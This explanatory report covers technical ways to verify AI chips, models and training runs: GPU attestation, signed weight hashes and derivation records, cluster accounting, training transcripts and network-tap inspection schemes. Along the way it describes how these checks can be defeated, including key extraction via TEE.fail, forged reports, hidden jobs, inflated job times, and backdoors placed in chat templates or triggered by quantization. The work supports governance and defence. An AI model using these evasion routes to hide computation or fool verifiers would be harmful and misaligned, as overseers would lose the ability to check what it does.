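A GPU can't vouch for a whole server. It depends on the host processor, which sends it programs and data. Nvidia's system therefore works with confidential computing on the host, in which an Intel or AMD processor encrypts a rented virtual machine's memory so that the hosting company can't read or alter it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Intel (2026) describes a joint attestation in which its own service checks the host processor, forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia and signs a combined result for up to eight GPUs. The documentation includes a sample result for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100:

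| Field | Sample value | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | GB100 | The chip's design |
| Unique ID | A 48-digit number | Which individual chip answered |
| Driver and firmware versions | 590.48.01 and 97.00.D9.00.35 | Which software to check for known flaws |
| Measurement result | Success | The measurements match Nvidia's approved values |
| Secure boot | True | The chip checks signatures when it starts |
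| Debugging | Disabled | Nobody can use debugging tools to look inside |
| Random number match | True | The report answers this challenge |
| Certificate status | Good; expires 31 December 9999 | Nvidia has not revoked the chip's certificates |

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists no field for the chip's owner, the purpose of the work, the data or the AI model. A GPU training a model to design pathogens could return the same report as one forecasting the weather, because both can use the same driver and firmware. The chip's unique ID can identify its owner only if a custody record connects the two. The model appears only if someone adds it, for example by having a program in the protected virtual machine put a hash of the weights into the host's report.

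Large jobs are also harder to verify. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 of Intel's eight-GPU requests, and even if every result were valid, that wouldn't show that the chips worked on the same job. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that encrypted links between chips could help verify which ones belong to a cluster, which would help test a developer's claims about the size of a run.

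Nvidia is moving in that direction for commercial reasons, and advertises protection across its whole Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. A June talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, covered how to attest the GPUs, processors and switches in such a rack as one system, and how to extend attestation to fleet monitoring. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network cards and the newest of its GPU-linking switches as able to attest too. A rack-level report could show which chips were in the same rack, but not what they computed.

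The protection behind the report varies by GPU generation. The H100 encrypts traffic to and from the host, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that its memory and its direct links to other GPUs are unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts both. Protection now slows most work only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with protection on and off, and found that protection slowed well-configured inference (running a finished model) by about 1–3% and eight-GPU training by 10–13%. Poor configuration could increase the inference slowdown to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing vendor, and they measured speed without testing security.

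### What the guarantee rests on

Everything above depends on the maker's keys staying secret and its signature algorithms staying secure. Anyone who obtained the keys that certify new GPUs could certify a software imitation, and its reports would pass. AMD signs its host processors' reports with the P-384 curve, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of confidential computing. P-384 is one of two stopgaps Valsorda recommends while organisations move to post-quantum signatures. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that algorithms built into hardware can be impossible to update, so if P-384 were broken too, some owners might have to replace their chips.

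The firmware also has to be correct. The AMD primer notes that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A match with the approved hash shows that the chip has the version Nvidia released, including any bugs. Gu and colleagues found that someone in control of the host could observe some information about the commands sent to an H100, and could possibly reorder, repeat or drop some of them. None of that would change the firmware hashes in the report. The researchers told Nvidia about their findings. Much of the system is closed, so it is hard for outsiders to look for similar flaws.

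The remedy for a stolen key is to revoke it quickly. The certificate in Intel's sample expires in the year 9999, so in practice a thief could use the key until Nvidia learned of the theft and revoked it.

Verifiers also need access to Nvidia's services. Intel says its service returns no result when Nvidia's is unavailable. Intel can run the verification step locally instead, but it still needs Nvidia's approved values and revocation data. A missing attestation may result from an outage, so it isn't proof of cheating.

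Physical protection is the weakest of these foundations, because a hosting company that wants to cheat has no reason to leave the hardware alone. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design treats the hosting company as untrusted when it manages the server's software, but relies on it not to tamper with the hardware.

### Attacks on confidential computing

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack they used to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases from fully updated machines that verifiers still trusted. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the server, and according to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs less than $1,000.

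With such a key, an attacker can make a server appear to be in any state. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the team forged an Intel report full of nonsensical measurements and that it passed at Intel's highest trust level. The stolen host keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because the GPUs rely on the host. An attacker could run AI workloads without protection while the verifier saw a valid result.

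TEE.fail came weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which also needed physical access but worked on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to protect against such attacks, and neither plans a firmware fix. The flaw is in the hardware that encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't realistic, so affected servers will stay vulnerable to anyone who can open them.

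*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a newer attack that used software alone to extract the secret from which an older AMD server chip, the EPYC Milan, derives its signing keys. Anyone with that secret can forge a report showing any firmware version, including one that supposedly fixes the flaw. An investigator should give little weight to a report from a Milan server unless there is other evidence that nobody compromised the server.

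*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the physical attacks confirm that designers were right not to promise protection against them. This exclusion is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company, which guards its data centres and would lose business if it tampered with servers. But it is a problem for an investigator who suspects the owner, because a smuggler with a warehouse of GPUs, or a company hiding a forbidden training run, has all the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

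*TEE Anchor* proposes a second endorsement, in which the organisation that operates a server vouches for it alongside the chip maker. Birkholz and colleagues had already suggested that owners might endorse only their own machines, because physical possession makes many attacks possible. If a thief used a stolen key on a machine elsewhere, the forged report would lack the operator's endorsement. This protects customers from outsiders, but to guard against a dishonest operator, a regulator would need an endorsement from someone else, such as an inspector who had examined and sealed the server.

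### Can rival states trust the same chip?

One response to these failures is to build better chips. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets and disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor would sit on the chip's data path, so it could check claims about the chip's work without trusting the rest of the server. A developer could then prove how much computation a training run used, or that a model had passed a safety test, without handing over the model. They estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could produce a design mature enough for industry to take over.

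This proposal addresses the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, because its guarantee wouldn't depend on the host processor's memory. It is less clear whether the enclosure could keep out a well-funded state. In their report on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara and colleagues list protecting against state-level attackers and protecting chip owners' privacy among the open problems.

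Time is another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years before enough chips have them. Even if work started now, they wouldn't be widespread until between 2032 and 2034, and the millions of accelerators already in use would still lack them.

The opposing view is that no chip, however well designed, can settle a dispute between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit certain training runs and to verify the limits with a guarantee processor. Each would suspect a back door in a chip made by the other. Publishing the design, as Ammann and Dalrymple recommend, lets both sides check it for flaws but doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Researchers have demonstrated sabotage that changes only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. Because the chip's layout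 stays the same, the change is very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent decades trying to build electronic instruments that both nuclear powers could trust, and succeeded only with very simple ones.

People who hold this view would treat the AI chips as untrusted and have each side check the work with its own equipment, bought from separate suppliers. The inspected state would commit to hashes of its data centre's activity, perhaps recorded from the network. The other state would pick random samples of that activity, and both sides' machines would re-run them in a sealed room on the site. Each side would need to trust only its own machine. If the results differed, the two sides would investigate.

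Re-running AI work takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for fully. The proposed solution is to pair each chip with a very simple controller that its owner can inspect. The controller gives the chip the inputs but withholds the answer that the inspected state claimed, then compares the two answers itself. Without the claimed answer, a sabotaged chip can't fake a match unless it does the computation. The inspected state also receives a copy of everything that leaves the room, so it can check that none of its secrets are included.

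This approach would work with chips that are already installed, and a single stolen key wouldn't defeat it. But it would need guards, seals, regular inspections and computations that different machines can reproduce exactly. If both sides bought parts with the same hidden flaw, the second check would add much less than it seemed to. The full system is still a design, so nobody knows how well it would withstand an attack by a determined state.

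The choice depends largely on who might cheat. A regulator can use commercial attestation today, with a performance loss of a few per cent, if the cloud company it oversees has little reason to physically tamper with its own servers. Between rival states, the case for separate checks is stronger, because the owner controls the hardware and neither side trusts the other's chip maker. Attestation could still be one of those checks, since a cheat would then have to forge attestation reports as well as fool the inspectors.

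*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that tampering with a chip should leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections. This is a more modest standard than making the chip unbreakable, but today's attestation doesn't meet it by itself, because a report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one. Physical seals and surprise inspections could supply that evidence, but only at sites inspectors know about.

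## Weight hashes and signed model records

An attestation report can identify a chip and its firmware without showing which model ran on it. To identify the model, an investigator usually starts with a hash of its weights. If the hash matches that of the files a developer released, the two models are the same, but a mismatch doesn't prove that they are different.

### What goes into the hash

A large model is usually stored as a folder of files. Some hold the weights, arranged in blocks of numbers called tensors. Others hold settings and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. A developer can hash each file, hash each tensor, or hash a manifest that lists every part and its hash.

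Two honest people can hash the same weights and get different results. Hashing tensor A followed by tensor B gives a different result from hashing B followed by A, so everyone has to use the same order, such as alphabetical by name. They also need the same number format, because converting 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones changes the bytes without changing any value. The record should include each tensor's shape too, since a 2×3 tensor can have the same bytes as a 3×2 one. Sharif's draft calls for joining the tensors in "canonical order" but never defines that order, so two companies could follow it correctly and still get different hashes.

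Metadata can also change a file's hash when the weights stay the same. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied models in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A newer version of one conversion program reproduced a model's weights exactly but wrote different metadata, which changes the file's hash. Another program can write the location of a file on the user's computer into the model file, so running the program from a different folder also changes the hash.

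Leaving out the metadata would be risky, though. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that hide a backdoor in the chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model, without changing the weights. A careful developer would therefore record one hash of the weights alone and another of the whole package.

Hashing even a very large model is affordable. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each:

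1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

2,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

SHA-256 has to process a file from start to finish, but a computer can hash separate parts at the same time. Hashing sixteen equal parts at once would take about a minute if the storage can deliver 32 GB a second. The manifest then has to include the part size, because a checker who splits the file differently will get different hashes.

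Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, timed the signing of a 14 GB model with and without parallel hashing. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing took 2.1 seconds with parallel hashing and 12.2 seconds without it. At the faster rate, two terabytes would take about five minutes. On a machine with two virtual processors, signing the 14 GB model took about two minutes either way, so the gain depends on the hardware.

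### Signing the manifest

The main format for signed manifests is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers weights, settings, tokenizers and even datasets as one unit. It works like this:

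1. The publisher's software hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It puts the manifest into a fixed layout and signs it.
3. The publisher releases the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares each result with the manifest.

IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* requires users to check, before verifying a Granite model, that nobody has added, removed or changed a file. A stray note in the model's folder could make verification fail even if the weights are unchanged, so an investigator should find out which file caused a failure before suspecting tampering.

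A publisher's signature also links a model to its publisher. If a website lists an unsigned hash beside a model, an attacker who controls the site can replace both. The attacker would also need the publisher's private key to forge a signature. The publisher also can't easily disown a signed model that turns out to contain a backdoor.

The user still has to get the right public key. In the procedure in Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, users download the model, the signature and the certificate from Nvidia's model catalogue service. An attacker who took over that service might be able to replace all three, so an investigator should get the certificate from a different source.

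OMS also supports signing without a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an account from a company such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that names the account. The signature then goes into a public log. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* recommends that companies watch the log for unexpected signatures, which could reveal a stolen account or a rogue employee. Anyone can open an account, so the checker must also know which account the publisher uses.

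*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. It recommends signing the model at both points. If the two manifests differ, an investigator knows the change happened between those two points and can ask who had access then.

Several large companies have adopted the format. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software, which it developed with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer says that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is adopting OMS. Nvidia's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the company now also uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent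 can load. A skill can change what an agent does without changing its weight hash.

### Bills of materials

A manifest covers one model, but a product may combine several models with datasets and ordinary software. An AI bill of materials lists these components. If a popular open model turns out to have a backdoor, a company that keeps good bills of materials can quickly find which of its products use that model.

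*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) proposes a basic set of fields for each model, including its name, version, supplier, original developer, licence, lineage and a cryptographic identifier such as a hash. The identifier matters because names aren't unique. The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already hold much of this information, but nobody has agreed on a required minimum. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published 48 "minimum elements" in 2026 and made none of them mandatory.

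Investigators often need the lineage field most, but it may well be empty. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. They want suppliers to mark such gaps as known unknowns, so that readers can tell whether the information was withheld or forgotten.

Records for public models are also incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 bills generated from Hugging Face repositories for completeness, and the average was 54.31 out of 100. The bills usually identified the model but lacked details specific to AI. A bill could score well even if many of its entries were false, because the score doesn't measure accuracy.

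### When the model changes

Developers usually modify models. They fine-tune a model by training it further on new examples, merge it with other models, or quantize it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Each change alters the hash of the complete model, but hashes of the separate layers can sometimes still reveal where the modified model came from.

| Change | Hash of all the weights | Hashes of separate layers |
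|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | Changes | One changes |
| Fine-tuning only the last few layers | Changes | Most still match |
| Fine-tuning every layer | Changes | All or nearly all change |
| Averaging the weights of two models | Changes | All or nearly all change |
| Quantizing from 16 bits to 4 | Changes | Most or all change |
| Adding an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights | Base model still matches | Base model still matches |

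*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a signing system that can record a separate hash for each layer of a model. If 90 of a suspect model's 96 layer hashes match those of an earlier model, the two almost certainly share an origin. But someone who wants to hide the connection can flip one unimportant bit in every layer, which changes every hash and barely affects the model's behavior. Mismatched hashes therefore can't show that two models are unrelated, and statistical tests of lineage may still connect them.

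### Signed derivation records

Whoever changes a model can keep the connection directly by signing a derivation record. The record contains the hashes of the old and new models, along with the method, settings and tools used to make the change. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every derived model, so that the signatures form a chain back to the original.

These records matter most for quantized models, because the person who compresses a model often isn't its developer. As Liu and Tsai point out, that person's signature on the compressed file proves only who made it. The signer could add a backdoor during compression and still produce a valid signature. With a derivation record, a checker can repeat the compression from the original weights and compare hashes.

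Few publishers provide enough information for that. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found none that fully recorded the software environment that produced its files. Up to 148 of the repositories had both the original weights and any calibration data available, so secrecy wasn't the main obstacle.

They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. The published details were enough to reproduce only one. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven exactly on a machine with an ordinary x86 processor. One detail was the list of tensors that the publisher had stored with extra precision. The other was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Tiny rounding differences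 can change the compressed values, and therefore the hash. In the one model they tested, choosing the setting that gives the same result on different processors raised a standard measure of prediction error by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Calibration data caused a further problem. Some compression tools first run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same text, and none of the 186 sets of results matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but using their own results changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 tensors. A derivation record therefore needs the hash of the exact calibration file, not just a description of how to recreate it.

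Sharif's draft includes a record for quantization but no field for the calibration file. It also lets checkers accept small errors in each layer, which is easier than reproducing a file exactly but less safe. Liu and Tsai made an edit small enough to pass their own statistical test, though an exact comparison would have caught it. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

Exact comparison can't catch harm already present in the original model. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once someone compresses them. Anyone who repeats the compression correctly will get the same malicious file, and its derivation record will be accurate.

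Fine-tuning is harder to check, because the checker would have to repeat some of the training or rely on the cluster's records and saved checkpoints. All derivation records also depend on the cooperation of whoever changes the model. A thief who fine-tunes stolen weights has no reason to name the victim, and could sign a record that falsely names an open model as the source. The victim can't write the missing record, because only the thief knows what was done to the weights. A hub could require derivation records for uploads, which would help with honest and careless users, but a thief could avoid that hub.

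### From the file to the answer

A valid signature on a vendor's model file doesn't prove that the file produced a particular answer. The vendor may have loaded a different file, or switched to a smaller model at a busy time to save money. An attacker could also change the weights after the server checks them but before it loads them.

*Sentry* narrows that last gap by hashing the weights as they load into the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi report that this is up to 269 times as fast as a comparable check on an ordinary processor, so a company could check a model every time it starts. But they assume that whoever runs the check is honest, so the system protects a company from a tampered download but doesn't protect customers if the company itself is dishonest.

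In an attested load, a program in a protected virtual machine adds the weight hash to the attestation report, which is meant to provide that protection. The verifier also has to know what the program does next, because a program that hashed the right model and then used another to answer would report the same weight hash. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) designed a system that would connect the hashing to hardware attestation. The faster hashing worked on existing hardware, but attestation had to wait for Intel's TDX Connect, which creates a secure link between a protected virtual machine and a GPU.

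An inference certificate covers a single answer. Sharif's draft describes a signed record containing hashes of the customer's request and the model's reply, the weight hash, the time and a sequence number. Suppose an agent made a bad payment after receiving a certain reply. If the operator kept the certificate and the text of the request and reply, an investigator could hash the text and check that it matches the hashes signed with the vendor's key. A match would make it hard for the vendor to deny sending the reply. If the operator kept only the certificate, the investigator would have no text to check against the hashes.

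The weight hash in such a certificate is weaker evidence, because a dishonest vendor can run a cheap model, insert the hash of an expensive one and sign the result. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes that software inside protected hardware issue the receipt, with a hash that points to the hardware's attestation evidence. The investigator must still obtain and check that evidence. The latest version of the draft covers protected environments from Amazon and Intel but not attestation of GPUs, where most large models run. Someone who extracted the hardware's keys, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could also forge the evidence behind a receipt.

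Both designs are individual proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not standards. Liu and Tsai cite a second version of Sharif's draft from August 2026, which is also an individual submission. A vendor's log today may record which model gave an answer, but investigators are unlikely to find a certificate that confirms it.

### What a published hash gives away

Nobody can work out secret weights from their hash, because there are far too many possible weights to try. But a published hash can still leak information about the company behind it.

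A published weight hash can reveal whether a company uses a known model. Suppose a start-up advertises its own medical model and publishes the weight hash. A rival can hash a few hundred popular open models in the same way and look for a match. A match might expose a false advertising claim, but an attacker could also use it to learn which model to practise on. Separate hashes for each layer reveal more, because they can match the unchanged layers of a partly fine-tuned copy that a single hash would miss.

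Repeated hashes also reveal when a secret model changes. In Sharif's design, every reply carries the weight hash in a header that the customer can read. By sending one question an hour, a competitor could learn to within an hour when the vendor replaced its model. If customers in two countries received different hashes on the same day, the competitor could guess that the vendor was testing a new version. Hashes of a model still in training would show how often the developer saved a checkpoint.

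Signing can leak information even if the weights stay private. Sigstore's public log shows which account signed something and when, which could reveal activity on an unannounced project. A company can avoid this by signing with its own keys or running a private copy of Sigstore, but outsiders then can't monitor the log for misuse.

For secret models, a salted commitment is safer than a plain hash, because only someone who receives the salt can test it against known models. The company hashes the weights once per model version, and each commitment to that hash then takes a fraction of a second. Each commitment needs a new salt, because reusing one would show when the weights changed, as a plain hash does. Customers can no longer compare the model with a public list of known versions, so a company that releases its weights openly should still publish the plain hash.

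## Cluster records: showing what was computed

A weight hash can identify a model, but it doesn't show how someone made or used the model. Investigators can look for that in the records of the cluster, the group of linked chips that ran the computation. Clusters produce detailed records for routine purposes such as billing and repairs, but the data-centre owner usually controls those records. An investigator who suspects the owner therefore has to check them against something the owner can't change.

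### What a cluster already records

People who use a cluster rarely choose their own chips. They submit a job to a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs. The scheduler creates a record of the job, and other systems add further records.

| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job record | The account behind the job, its start and end times, its chips and usually the command that started it | Several people may share the account, and the job's name can be anything |
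| Chip telemetry | How busy each chip was, and its memory use, temperature and power | Permitted and forbidden jobs can look alike |
| Storage log | Which datasets and weights the job read, and what it saved | A file's name may not match its contents |
| Network traffic | Which machines worked together, and how much data entered and left | Encryption hides the contents |
| Power readings | Whether many chips were busy when the scheduler listed no jobs | They don't separate one job from another |
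| Checkpoints | The model at successive moments, which an investigator can test | The owner may delete them |

An investigator usually needs several records to work out what a job did, because one record seldom reveals much. Suppose the scheduler shows that 2,000 chips spent nine days on a job called "test", and the storage log shows that the job read 40 terabytes of text and wrote a two-terabyte file every three hours. The job was probably training a large model, because a job that answered customers' questions would have loaded its weights once and then exchanged small messages with computers outside the cluster. To learn what the model was for, the investigator would have to look at the text or test one of the saved files.

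An administrator can edit the scheduler's database, delete old logs or run a job without using the scheduler. Records held by someone else are therefore better evidence. The electricity supplier has its own meter readings, and a customer who rents chips keeps the invoices. A cloud company has a commercial reason to record jobs fully, because it can't easily bill for hours it didn't record. A developer that runs jobs in its own data centre doesn't have that reason, and no customer has invoices to compare with its logs.

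### Compute accounting

Accurate job records are of little use if they omit the most important job. Compute accounting looks for missing jobs by checking whether the recorded work adds up to everything the chips could have done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this as a separate task from checking that each declared job is accurate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use compute accounting to prove that it has not done something, such as train a model above a certain size. The developer would show that its verified jobs account for the data centre's total capacity and that none of them contributed to such a model.

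Take a cluster of 10,000 chips over a 30-day month:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Recorded jobs | 6,600,000 |
| Recorded idle time | 300,000 |
| Unexplained | 300,000 |

To convert the unexplained hours into operations, a verifier can use the formula in Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which multiplies peak speed, utilisation, time and the number of chips. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so:

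300,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

The gap is almost enough computation to train Covenant-72B, which matched the quality of Meta's Llama-2-70B. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and Rahman describes it as the largest published run to use a leading family of methods for training across separate sites. The gap is below the 10<sup>24</sup> limit on training in the proposed treaty that Rahman examines, but above its 10<sup>23</sup> limit on fine-tuning. Three months with gaps this size would together exceed the training limit too, so a verifier has to add up the gaps over time. The H100 also runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a cautious verifier would double the estimate.

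A gap of this size could come from hardware failures rather than cheating. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example cluster would have 144 failures in a month. If each failure stopped all the chips for 12 minutes and nobody recorded the stoppages, they would explain 288,000 of the 300,000 missing chip-hours. Repair logs and chip telemetry could support that explanation.

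Honest developers can also count operations differently. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them adds about a third to the work, so a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations might perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The job record therefore has to show whether its count includes recomputation.

An owner could hide computation by overstating how long each recorded job took. If every job really took 5% less time than recorded, the owner would have 330,000 chip-hours for secret work, and the unexplained row could still read zero. To catch this, a verifier needs to know how fast each job should run on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling as an open research problem.

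The owner could also report busy chips as idle. A busy H100 draws up to 700 watts and an idle one roughly a tenth of that, so a power meter offers some protection. But if all 300,000 hours reported as idle were really busy, the chips' power use for the month would be only about 4% higher than if the report were true. Kimpson, Baker and Graham constructed a cheating schedule for the older A100 that hid about ten times as large a share of capacity from a power reading.

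### Training transcripts

Compute accounting depends on the job records being true. For a training run, a verifier can test them with a training transcript, which contains the saved checkpoints, the order of the training data and the settings. The check works like this:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and gives the verifier a hash of each one at the time.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints.
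3. For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start and trains it on the recorded data with the recorded settings.
4. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed using transcripts to enforce rules on large training runs. The technique came from proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme for settling disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copied the finished weights wouldn't have the intermediate checkpoints, so the developer could prove ownership by showing them.

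Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original. Re-running 30 of 1,000 segments would take 3% as much. Like other spot checks, this would probably catch widespread falsification but miss a single false segment, which may be enough for a developer to slip in weights it trained elsewhere on forbidden data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) addresses this with checks that need little enough compute to run on every segment. One tests for outliers in how the model's error on test text changes during training. Another measures how far the weights move between checkpoints. If the developer swapped in weights from another run, either measure might jump.

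The verifier should choose which segments to check at random, after the developer has committed to the hashes. A developer who knows the selection rule in advance can cheat by doing the real training for only the segments that will be checked. The original proof-of-learning scheme used a fixed rule, and later researchers forged transcripts that passed.

Transcripts are large. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints fill two petabytes. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimiser's running averages, which can multiply the storage needed several times. Few developers would share a transcript with an outsider, because it contains their data, weights and methods.

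### Runs that don't repeat exactly

An honest developer can fail the check as well. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order can depend on which finishes first. In training, each step starts from the result of the last one, so tiny differences grow.

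*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor repeats the developer's entire training run, and both sides put their checkpoints into Merkle trees. If the roots match, the developer passes. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes further down the trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then re-runs only the disputed segment and penalises whichever side was wrong. The scheme requires exact repetition, so it always fails on ordinary hardware, where rounding differences make the roots differ even when both sides are honest. The paper therefore concentrates on preventing those differences.

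Verifiers could accept small differences instead, but that leaves room for cheating. Liu and Tsai's edited model passed a statistical test but still completed a sentence wrongly. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) avoided repeating the computation by using a security chip found in most servers to measure the software and sign a record connecting the training data and code to the finished weights. The prototype covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. Like other forms of attestation, it is vulnerable because the data-centre owner has physical access to the server.

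### Recording the traffic

A newer approach collects evidence outside the servers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes attaching network taps, which copy passing traffic, to data-centre cables. Taps are already common. Germany's main stock exchange, for example, uses 60 to capture and timestamp trading traffic. The design is meant for an agreement between rival states, where the inspected state may want to cheat and the verifier may want to steal its secrets.

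The inspected side first divides its chips into groups, perhaps a few hundred in each, that can communicate with the outside only through a tapped cable. The rest goes as follows:

1. The tap hashes each batch of traffic and sends out only the hash. It doesn't interpret the contents.
2. Both sides store the hash and note when it arrived. The tap doesn't send its own timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide stolen data in their last digits.
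3. The data centre recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
4. It keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks intervals at random and asks to have them opened.
6. The data centre feeds the traffic for those intervals into a sealed evaluation room on its own site. Machines there check it against the hashes, re-run the computation and test it against the agreed rules.
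7. Only the agreed result leaves the room, such as the hashes of any intervals that broke a rule.

The data centre can still put false entries in its list of jobs, but it has to decide what traffic to send before it knows which intervals the verifier will open. It can't change the record of that traffic afterwards without causing a hash mismatch. The verifier can also reanalyse old intervals with better software, so any cheating has to escape detection by future methods as well as current ones.

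Re-running the computation in step 6 raises the problem of rounding again. For inference, Cankaya argues that a verifier can repeat the computation exactly if the data centre avoids calculations whose order depends on timing, and records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last item changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a four-billion-parameter model this way in software, without needing identical chips. The software is slow, but the verifier only has to run it on the intervals it opens.

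Training is harder to tap than inference because a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, whereas a group of a few hundred can run a trained model on its own. The verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one group or tap the much faster cables inside it. Cankaya expects that tapping those cables would require sampling the light instead of recording everything, and engineers are still testing whether that works.

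A cheat might also try to bypass the cable, for example by sending data through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya doesn't expect to block such channels completely, but thinks defenders could keep them below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but a few stolen passwords or a short set of instructions would get through in seconds.

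A hidden job that sends nothing out would leave little trace in the traffic. Cankaya suggests an optional check for this, which is to fill the chips' memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight time limit. If the machines can return the pieces in time, they have no room left for a secret model. For a few hundred chips, filling the working memory would take tens of minutes and filling the disks would take hours.

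### How many intervals to open

If a fraction *f* of the intervals break a rule and the verifier opens *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 1% of intervals in violation and 300 opened, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Intervals opened | Chance of detection if 1% break a rule | Chance of detection if 0.1% break a rule |
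|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

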